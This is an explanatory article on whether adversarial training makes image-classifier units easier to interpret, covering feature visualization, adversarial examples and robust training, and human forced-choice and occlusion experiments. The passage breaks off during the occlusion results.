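# Do adversarially robust networks help people predict what their units respond to? Evidence from human experiments

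## What are units, feature visualizations and adversarially robust networks?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "keyboard". Most of the classifiers discussed here learned from ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training sets millions of numerical weights without anyone writing in the visual features by hand, so researchers have to work out from the finished network what its parts respond to. One of the oldest ways to do this is to look for the images that activate each part most.

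Adversarial robustness began as a separate subject in computer security. A network is adversarially robust if small changes to an image don't change its answer, even when an attacker chooses the changes most likely to cause a mistake. Researchers later noticed that computer-generated images of what a network's units respond to looked cleaner for robust networks than for ordinary ones, and many took this as a sign that the units of robust networks were easier to understand. To test this, experimenters show people what a unit responds to and then see whether they can predict how it will respond to a new image.

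### From a channel to a single number

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel has a filter, a small block of learned weights, which the network slides across the layer's input. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the input matches the filter's pattern. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, a filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. Filters in later layers work on the outputs of earlier channels instead of on pixels. Channels in early layers therefore tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and channels in later layers to objects or parts of objects.

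A channel's activation map is the grid of sums it produces. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that displays these maps live from webcam video. The fifth convolutional layer of their network, a near copy of AlexNet, has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 × 13 values. Channel 151 responds to human and animal faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

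A map of 169 numbers is awkward if the aim is to rank images, so the human experiments reduce it to one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, treat each channel as one unit and take the mean of its map:

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{W}A_{pq}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $A$ is the activation map, $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, and $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for that image. Taking the mean discards location, which is mostly harmless because a face on the left gives roughly the same activation as the same face on the right. It also favors patterns that fill the frame, so a weak texture across the whole image can produce a higher activation than one strong match in a corner. On a 13 × 13 map, for example, one cell at 50 with zeros elsewhere averages to about 0.3, while a map with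 1 in every cell averages to 1.

### Two ways to show what a unit responds to

The simpler way to find what a unit responds to is to search a dataset. Researchers run every image through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep the images with the highest activations, which are the unit's natural exemplars. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) uses exemplars from ImageNet's validation set, which the network does not see in training.

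Natural exemplars are real photographs, which contain more than one thing. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably all show birds, and a viewer could not easily tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind. The top images can also miss some of what a unit responds to. In Yosinski and colleagues' network, channel 2 of the fifth layer responds most strongly to dog faces but also responds to flowers. Its top nine images all show dog faces, and none contains a flower.

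The alternative is to build an image from scratch. A neural network is differentiable with respect to its input: for every pixel, a computer can calculate whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation, and by how much. Gradient ascent uses this repeatedly. It starts from random noise, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates, and moves again. The image at the end is a feature visualization. Yosinski and colleagues write the goal as

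$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\big(a_i(x)-R_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, $R_\theta(x)$ is a regularization penalty on images with unwanted properties, and $\theta$ stands for the penalty's settings. In practice they replaced the penalty with a clean-up operation $r_\theta$ after each step of size $\eta$:

$$x\leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

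One of their clean-up operations blurs the image slightly. Another shrinks all pixel values, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the result.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show that without the penalty, the image fills with high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything in particular. They say they do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but they suspect layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Blurring suppresses the noise, but it also suppresses edges, which are a legitimate part of what many units respond to.

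Their own recipe relies more on random movement. Before each of its 2,560 steps, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops doing so after a shift, so over many steps the ascent builds up patterns that still activate the unit when they move a little.

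A second problem is that one run of gradient ascent tends to give one picture, but a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. For one unit in GoogLeNet (another ImageNet classifier, also known as Inception V1), the plain procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together and added a diversity term, which lowers the score when the images resemble one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. In a later layer, using the diversity term revealed a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Zimmermann and colleagues use the term because without it, the images for a unit with several unrelated triggers could all show the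 same one. However, penalizing similarity can also add things to the images that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes.

So the look of a feature visualization depends partly on the unit and partly on the researcher's choices about penalties, shifts and diversity. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum of regularization. With weak regularization, the image contains little that the unit does not respond to, but it may have little to do with how the network behaves on real photographs. With strong regularization, the image looks realistic, but perhaps because of the regularizer. A network that needs less regularization to give a readable image would therefore seem to have an advantage when networks are compared.

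### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial examples are closely related to the noise in unregularized feature visualizations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by changing a real one in a small, carefully chosen way to get a wrong output. For example, a classifier may correctly label a photograph "panda" but give another label to a copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect early on in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found the changes by maximizing the network's prediction error, and a change made for one network could also fool a second one trained on a different part of the dataset.

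Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image by changing each input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. If a weighted sum over $n$ input values has weights of average size $m$, moving every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, the input size in Yosinski and colleagues' network, has 154,587 values, so with $\epsilon=0.007$ the sum grows by about $1{,}080\,m$, although no single value changes visibly.

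Standard training has no term that would prevent this. It looks for weights $\theta$ (a different use of the letter from the one above) that make the average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the network is about image $x$ with correct label $y$. Adversarial training changes what it averages. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem. With the limit on changes that matters here, it reads

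$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ to each training image that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, attack and training alternate. Projected gradient descent changes the image in a few steps that raise the loss, and brings the change back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. The network then trains on the altered image with the correct label.

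The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, describe it as a radius around each training image within which the network should stay stable. Setting it to zero gives standard training. The subscript 2 means that the size of a change is measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white (nine colour values, each changed by 1), or to change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by about 0.008 each. Attackers would normally prefer something closer to the second.

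Training on worst-case perturbations rather than random ones makes a large difference. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with an early version of the method, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

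A weakness of the min-max formulation is that no one can guarantee that the attack used in training finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images.

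### One pair of networks

For example, *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares a standard and a robust version of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design. The standard network came ready-made from the PyTorch software library. Chen and colleagues trained the robust one with an L2 budget of 3, using seven attack steps of size 0.5 on each image. They tested both networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, first clean and then under the same attack.

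| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Images under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.13% | 0.35% |
| Robust | 57.90% | 36.11% |

Under attack, the standard network classifies about 175 of the 50,000 images correctly, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The robust network classifies about 18,000 correctly, but its accuracy on clean images is 18 percentage points lower than the standard network's. In the same paper, the robust versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet are also more accurate under attack and less accurate on clean images than the standard versions. GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean images drops even more, from 69.78% to 43.57%.

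These numbers are specific to this pair and this attack. A stronger attack could lower the 36.11%, and the figure is a poor guide to the best robust accuracy anyone can reach today. The numbers also may not apply to the robust ResNet-50 in Zimmermann and colleagues' human experiment. They credit that network to Salman and colleagues, who trained networks at a range of budgets, and to earlier work on robustness and accuracy.

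Adversarial training changes a network substantially. The two networks share an architecture and a dataset, but the robust one is much worse at its ordinary task and far better at resisting attack. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found that the effects extend far beyond the small neighbourhoods that the budget covers, and that simple gradient ascent on a robust network produces recognizable pictures without any regularization. People who study the images that activate a robust network's units may or may not predict those units' responses better than they would for a standard network, even if the images are recognizable.

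## Why were robust networks expected to be easier to understand?

In a standard network, the fastest way for gradient ascent to raise a unit's activation is usually to add a faint pattern across all the pixels, which looks like noise to people. Adversarial training penalizes a network for reacting to faint patterns, so researchers expected fewer of them to work on a robust network. To raise the activation much, gradient ascent would then have to make changes that people can see, and those changes should show what the unit responds to.

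### Where the faint patterns come from

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a small mathematical model to show why a standard classifier would rely on faint patterns at all. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and $d+1$ input values:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

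The strong value $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak value is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$ but is mostly noise. With $d=10{,}000$ weak values and $\eta=0.04$, guessing the label from one of them succeeds only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak values has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

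An attacker who may shift every value by $2\eta$, or 0.08, can move the average from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong value. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and that adversarially training a simple linear classifier gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, the same as using the strong value alone.

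The weak values carry real information about the label, so training rewards a standard network for using patterns like them. Adversarial training makes the network stop using that information, which may explain why robust networks are less accurate on clean images. It also means that a robust network has learned different features from a standard one, so its visualizations can describe only its own units, not those of a standard network.

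Tsipras and colleagues connect robustness to human vision. People don't react to tiny pixel changes either, so a robust network's features should be closer to the ones people use. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior, a preference about what the network should learn that researchers build into its training. But a network can ignore tiny changes, as people do, and still respond to different large changes than people do. The training objective also constrains only the loss of the whole network, so a unit in a middle layer could keep reacting to faint patterns as long as later layers cancel out the effect. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether individual units change as hoped.

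### The early evidence

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges similar ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the loss most. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

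The researchers also attacked the networks with much larger image changes than they allowed in training (on Restricted ImageNet, an L2 limit of 40 instead of 1). Attacking a robust network often produced images that looked like members of another class, while attacking a standard network produced noisy versions of the original photographs. The researchers judged these images by eye, and they call their gradient experiments "only exploratory". The experiments also concern the network's loss, not the activation of any particular unit.

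Engstrom and colleagues studied units more directly, using the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, whose output they call the representation $R(x)$. Each component of $R(x)$ is the average of one channel's activation map, so it is one unit's activation. They raised one component at a time by gradient ascent, starting from random photographs or noise. The ascent took 200 steps of size 1 without regularization, so the image could move more than 60 times as far as the training budget of 3. With the robust network, raising the same component produced the same recognizable concept from different starting images. With the standard network, the result often still resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. By stopping the ascent early, Engstrom and colleagues could also add a feature such as stripes or "red limbs" to a photograph while keeping the rest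 of it.

They judged these results by eye as well. They also compared the visualizations with real photographs, and reported that the same concepts appear in the test photographs that most activate each component. This is a sensible check but a small one, since the figure shows only two randomly chosen components with three top photographs each.

One of their measurements does not depend on anyone's impression of a picture. They tried to alter a photograph so that its representation would match that of a different photograph. With the standard network, they could get close with a change that left the photograph looking almost the same. With the robust network, the representations stayed well apart until the changes allowed were much larger than any used in training. So the faint patterns that move a standard network's representation have far less effect on a robust one's. This is good evidence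 for the first half of the argument, at least in the layer they measured, but Zimmermann and colleagues' human experiment draws its units from layers throughout the network.

The choice of layer also matters for the visualizations. Engstrom and colleagues found that, even without regularization, the robust network's visualizations were more recognizable than regularized ones from two standard networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16. Olah and colleagues had already remarked that units in the GoogLeNet layer used in this comparison did not seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. The comparison therefore uses a layer where standard networks do badly, and the gap could be smaller in other layers.

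In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used robust classifiers to make and edit images. To generate an image of a class, they drew a rough starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then changed it to reduce the classifier's loss for the class. Similar procedures filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution photographs and turned sketches into animals. Most of these applications used class scores, but one changed a chosen part of the image to increase a single component of the representation, for example to paint in grass or sky.

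The generated images looked realistic enough for Santurkar and colleagues to compare them with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The robust classifier's ImageNet samples did better than BigGAN's on the Inception Score (259.0 versus 233.1), which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. They did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 versus 7.4), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more similar. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often affect other networks too, and would therefore get the confident predictions that raise the Inception Score. If that is right, a confident label from another network is weak evidence that an image is meaningful to a person. The classifier behind these images was also only 45% accurate, so a network evidently does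 not have to be very good at recognizing images to generate realistic ones.

Later work supports the basic observation about gradients, but too much robustness can weaken the effect. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and reported better images than with a standard classifier. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely a classifier's gradients match a separate estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the match improved with robustness up to an intermediate level and then got worse. Excessively robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures also had lower accuracy and a worse match. So a result for one robust network may not hold for networks trained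 with other perturbation budgets.

### From pictures to understanding

According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing hypothesis was that readable gradients appear in robust classifiers but not in standard ones, and that this indicates robust classifiers learn features closer to human vision. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, had already predicted that this would make robust networks more interpretable, but it also warned that the claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualizations. Some AI safety researchers recommended adversarial training as a good way to make networks more interpretable internally. They relied heavily on Engstrom and colleagues' visualizations, but conceded that Engstrom and colleagues had not used them for an engineering task.

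The weak point in this reasoning is the step from readable pictures to understandable units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that similar reasoning had misled interpretability researchers before. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after all of a network's weights were reset to random values. Many of the maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network. Leavitt and Morcos also cite two human studies, one of which found that saliency maps did not help people predict a network's behaviour, while the other found only a weak benefit.

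The gradient plots in Tsipras and colleagues' paper are a simple kind of saliency map, and they looked good partly because they followed edges. I think the criticism applies less to them than to most saliency maps, because the same procedure produced noise for the standard networks, so the difference must come from the networks. But the plots don't show which edges the network needs, and nobody tested whether they help a person predict its outputs.

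A recognizable feature visualization can also fail to show which feature activates the unit, just as photographs of birds can for a unit that responds to feathers. If a visualization shows a crab's red legs, a person could only guess whether a red flower or a pale crab would activate the unit more. Santurkar and colleagues had a related problem with a robust classifier they had trained to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and attempts to turn zebras into horses failed. The failed images exposed the mistake, but training against small changes had not stopped the classifier from relying on the background.

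Even a perfect visualization can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example by Ferenc Huszár about a unit that responds to random pixel noise. One way to make it concrete is to let the unit's activation measure how probable an image $x$ is under noise with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value:

$$a(x)=-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The maximum is at $x=\mu$, which is a flat grey square. Real samples of the noise look like television static, and in a 224 × 224 colour image nearly all of them lie about $388\,\sigma$ from the grey square. Someone who saw only the visualization would not expect the unit to respond to static. Adversarial training would not fix this, because gradient ascent has found the true maximum, which is unlike the images that the unit normally responds to.

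The pictures' value as evidence also depends on who chose and judged them. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting visualizations invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can let researchers see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. The robustness papers partly guard against cherry-picking. Santurkar and colleagues show random samples and some failures, and Engstrom and colleagues show randomly chosen components alongside selected ones. Confirmation bias remains a problem because the people judging the pictures knew which network was robust and what the argument predicted.

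### Two claims that experiments can separate

Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, to test with people any method meant to inform them, and to separate the properties of a method from those of the system it examines. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adopts their standard and asks for clear criteria for success or failure, which "the picture looks meaningful" does not provide.

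Robustness could help people understand a network's units in two ways. It could improve the visualizations, because gradient ascent would produce fewer meaningless patterns. People would then learn more about a unit from its synthetic image, although the unit itself might be as hard to understand as before. Robustness could also make the unit itself easier to understand, for instance because it responds to one visible thing instead of a mixture.

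Showing people natural exemplars instead of feature visualizations can distinguish the claims. Choosing a photograph from a dataset involves no gradient ascent, so a better visualization method cannot make the photographs more useful. If only the visualizations have improved, people should predict a robust network's units better from synthetic images but not from photographs. If the units themselves have become easier to understand, people should predict them better from both.

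This comparison is imperfect because adversarial training does not preserve individual units. Unit 40 in the standard network and unit 40 in the robust network may respond to unrelated things, so experimenters have to compare averages over many units, and a better average would not by itself explain what had changed. The comparison still keeps researchers from automatically treating a gain with synthetic images, such as the one Zimmermann and colleagues measured for a robust ResNet-50, as evidence that the units are easier to understand.

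## How do experiments test whether a person understands a unit?

In the human experiments, a participant sees images that show what a unit responds to, and then must pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The researchers have already run both photographs through the network, so they know which answer is right. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced-choice task. Someone who guesses is right half the time.

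Borowski and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use such a task on units in a network's middle layers. Earlier human studies of explanation methods had covered only networks' final decisions.

### One trial with a feather unit

Suppose again that a unit responds to feathers. In the natural condition, the right side of the screen shows nine reference photographs that activate the unit strongly, and the left side shows nine from the low end of its range. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the network sets negative values to zero, so the photographs on the left can have activations well below zero. Two query photographs, one from each end of the range, appear in the middle. In the synthetic condition, the queries are still photographs, but the 18 reference images are feature visualizations, nine optimized to raise the activation and nine to lower it.

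In one trial, the nine photographs on the right might all show birds, while the ones on the left show keyboards, bowls of soup and other indoor objects. The queries might be an eagle in flight and a bookcase. A participant who decides that the eagle goes with the birds clicks a number under it, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident". A green box then marks the correct image. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long each answer takes.

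The participant is right about the eagle, but the answer doesn't reveal what they think the unit responds to. Someone who thinks it responds to feathers would pick the eagle, and so would someone who thinks it responds to beaks, claws or blue sky. The photographs on the left can sometimes help. If two of them showed aeroplanes against a blue sky, the participant could rule out the sky. They are less likely to separate feathers from beaks, because most photographs that contain one also contain the other. A feather boa and a rubber duck could separate them as a pair of queries, but such a pair would come up only by luck, because the researchers choose queries by how strongly they activate the unit, not by what they show.

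Participants can also answer correctly by elimination. Some told Borowski and colleagues that when one query clearly resembled the weakly activating images, they chose the other. This is a legitimate use of the reference images, but it means participants can answer correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to.

Unit 720, in one of GoogLeNet's last layers, is a real unit that resembles the imaginary one. Its visualizations contain fairly clear bird-like shapes. All ten participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment answered correctly for this unit, both with photographs and with visualizations. They could evidently recognize the kind of image that activates it, but their answers don't show whether activating it takes a whole bird or just the plumage.

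Borowski and colleagues explain the task in plain language as choosing which of the middle images is more similar to the reference images on the right. So the task measures whether people can recognize a pattern that the reference images share and find it in a new photograph.

### Choosing references and queries

For each unit, Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by activation and kept the 200 highest and the 200 lowest. They divided each group of 200 into ten blocks of 20 by rank and shuffled the images within each block. They then made 20 sets, each with one image from every block. Each set therefore has ten images from each end of the ranking, nine as references and one as the query.

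This keeps references and queries apart, so participants can't find the answer by looking for a copy. It also gives different participants different photographs for the same unit, so the results depend less on any single image. However, results vary more between participants, because some sets are easier than others. The researchers used copies only in a few "catch trials", to check that people were paying attention. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

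A bug made the code take every tenth image instead of every twentieth, as planned, so the sets used only 110 of the 200 images, and the strongly activating query always came from ranks 91 to 110. An image at rank 110 is in the top 0.22% of the validation set, so the bug probably made little difference to the difficulty.

Taking queries from the two ends of the ranking makes the task as easy as the dataset allows, because no other photographs differ more in how strongly they activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues chose such queries to get an upper bound on how much the reference images can help, and they warn that people may do worse with less extreme queries. Using only extreme queries also means that the test covers very little of the unit's behaviour. A feather unit might respond moderately to fur or palm leaves, but a participant who didn't know this could score just as well, because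 such photographs would be among the 49,600 that the experiment never uses. In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also ran harder versions with less extreme queries.

### Photographs against feature visualizations

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, ten participants familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 GoogLeNet units. The researchers drew 36 of the units at random from across the network and picked the other nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. Each participant judged every unit three times with different queries: once with natural exemplars, once with feature visualizations and once with no reference images.

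Participants were right in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural exemplars and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations (the ± values are two standard errors). Without reference images they were close to chance, which means they could not work out the answer from the queries alone.

The difference between 92% and 82% is larger than it looks, since people also get some answers right by guessing. As a rough correction, assume that a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. The expected share of correct answers $p$ is then

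$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2p-1$$

If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with visualizations. In practice, participants are often partly sure, so these numbers give only a rough estimate of the gap.

When participants answered correctly, they also took about 3.7 seconds less on average with photographs than with visualizations, and they chose the highest confidence rating much more often. A few said the visualizations were exhausting to understand.

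The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 units. Borowski and colleagues avoided technical terms with the lay participants, describing the strongly activating images as a computer program's "favorite images" and asking them to find another favorite. The researchers had expected experts to do better, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. With only 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for experts, but a large one is unlikely. This matters because later studies recruited their participants online.

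This experiment also varied how many reference images people saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for a photograph and 64 ± 5% for a visualization. Accuracy tended to rise when people saw nine images instead of one, or when they also saw weakly activating images, and it rose more with photographs than with visualizations. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment, accuracy was 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with visualizations.

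Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used nine of the units from the first experiment and recruited 260 people, each of whom saw only one type of reference image. They chose this number to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

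| Forced-choice experiment | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First lab experiment (10 people) | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second lab experiment, nine images of each kind (23 people) | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second lab experiment, one strongly activating image (23 people) | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Online repetition (260 people) | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Participants did better with photographs than with visualizations in every experiment, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is less certain. The gap was 10 points in the first lab experiment and 19 in both the second lab experiment and the online repetition. Results in the two lab experiments were similar for photographs but differed by 10 points for visualizations, although both experiments used the same network and visualization method. The units and participants changed between experiments,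 and either change could explain the difference.

Units also differ a lot from one another. Borowski and colleagues found that the easy ones tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. For one difficult unit, only four of ten participants were right with visualizations, but nine were right with photographs. For another it was the other way round, with four right from photographs and nine from visualizations. So photographs are better on average but not for every unit. Ten answers are also too few to say much about a single unit. Someone who guesses gets at least eight out of ten right with a probability of

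$$\frac{45+10+1}{1024}\approx 5.5\%$$

If participants only guessed, two or three of the 45 units would still look easy. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right image and do not know how participants did it.

People who publish feature visualizations often choose attractive ones, so Borowski and colleagues checked whether their hand-picked units were easier than the random ones. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for photographs or visualizations separately, but it was significant when they pooled the two conditions (p = 0.035). There may be a small effect, but nine hand-picked units were too few to measure it precisely. Even for the hand-picked units, participants did better with photographs than with visualizations.

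The researchers also asked participants to rate how intuitive the visualizations seemed, from −100 to +100. They showed visualizations of three units they expected to be interpretable, each alongside photographs that activate the same unit. Ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. Yet visualizations raised accuracy far above chance in the main task, so people can learn from a picture that doesn't seem intuitive to them. This is a reason not to judge robust networks only by how their visualizations look, although three units is a small sample.

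### Covering part of a photograph

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue for synthetic images because optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what tends to appear alongside the cause. For example, gradient ascent on a unit that responds to feathers should not add blue sky. The forced-choice task is a poor test of this advantage, because a participant who thinks the unit responds to sky will usually still pick the correct image, such as a photo of an eagle in flight.

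After reviewers and audiences commented on the first paper, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task for their 2021 paper. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict what happens when part of the image disappears. They took a photograph $x$ that strongly activates the unit and covered part of it with a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. With $x_p$ for the photograph covered at position $p$, and $a$ for the unit's activation as before, they looked for the two positions

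$$p_{\text{low}}=\arg\min_p a(x_p),\qquad p_{\text{high}}=\arg\max_p a(x_p)$$

The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, a photograph, and two copies of that photograph, each partly covered by a square. One square hides what the unit responds to most, and the other leaves as much of it visible as possible. The participant picks the copy they think activates the unit more, which amounts to predicting which square lowers the activation more.

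With the eagle, one square might cover a wing and the other a patch of sky. A participant who thinks the unit responds to sky would now choose the wrong copy, so the task can expose a mistake that the original task would miss. Zimmermann and colleagues explained the task to participants with a similar example, using unit 720, which appears to respond to birds. They took a photograph of a bird, a dog and water, and placed one square over the bird and the other over the dog.

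The method is still too coarse to tell some features apart. The square is 90 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, so it covers 16% of the image. On a small bird, it would hide both the beak and most of the feathers. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a square of fixed size and shape limits how precisely they can cover the relevant part of the image.

They tested 18 GoogLeNet units, two from each of nine layers, under five conditions with 50 online participants each. Participants saw natural exemplars, feature visualizations, a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations, partly blurred photographs, or no references. The blurred photographs left only the square region that activates the unit most in focus, which should point participants to the important part. The two first authors also answered all the trials, to see how well a motivated person could do.

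| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers | Time per trial (online) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixture of both | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for feature visualizations, but its results section and the project page give 67 ± 4%. Online participants did significantly worse without reference images than with any of the four types, which did not differ significantly from one another. Feature visualizations therefore helped a little, by about seven points, but they did not help more than photographs, as they should have if they were better at isolating causes.

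Carelessness does not seem to explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded anyone who failed practice or catch trials or who answered suspiciously fast, and the two researchers did only one to six points better than online participants when they had references. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers had designed the task and went through the same images several times, but those advantages should have raised their scores, which makes 69% with visualizations look even less impressive.

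Participants without references were correct 60% of the time, even though they had no information about the unit. They could still assume that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules of this kind. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides less variation in pixel values. Choosing the copy whose square hides the region less likely to attract people's gaze, according to a separate model, was correct 61% of the time. Participants with visualizations were therefore only about four points better than a rule that ignores the unit.

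People may have relied on such cues even when they had references. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Participants who saw photographs had an average kappa of 0.33 with one another and 0.40 with the rule about attracting gaze. The uncertainties overlap, so these participants may not have agreed more with the rule than with one another. Still, some of their correct answers may reflect what stands out in a photograph more than what they learned about the unit. Participants who saw visualizations agreed less with one another (kappa of 0.14).

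The difficulty also depended on how much the two squares differed in their effect, which Zimmermann and colleagues express relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph:

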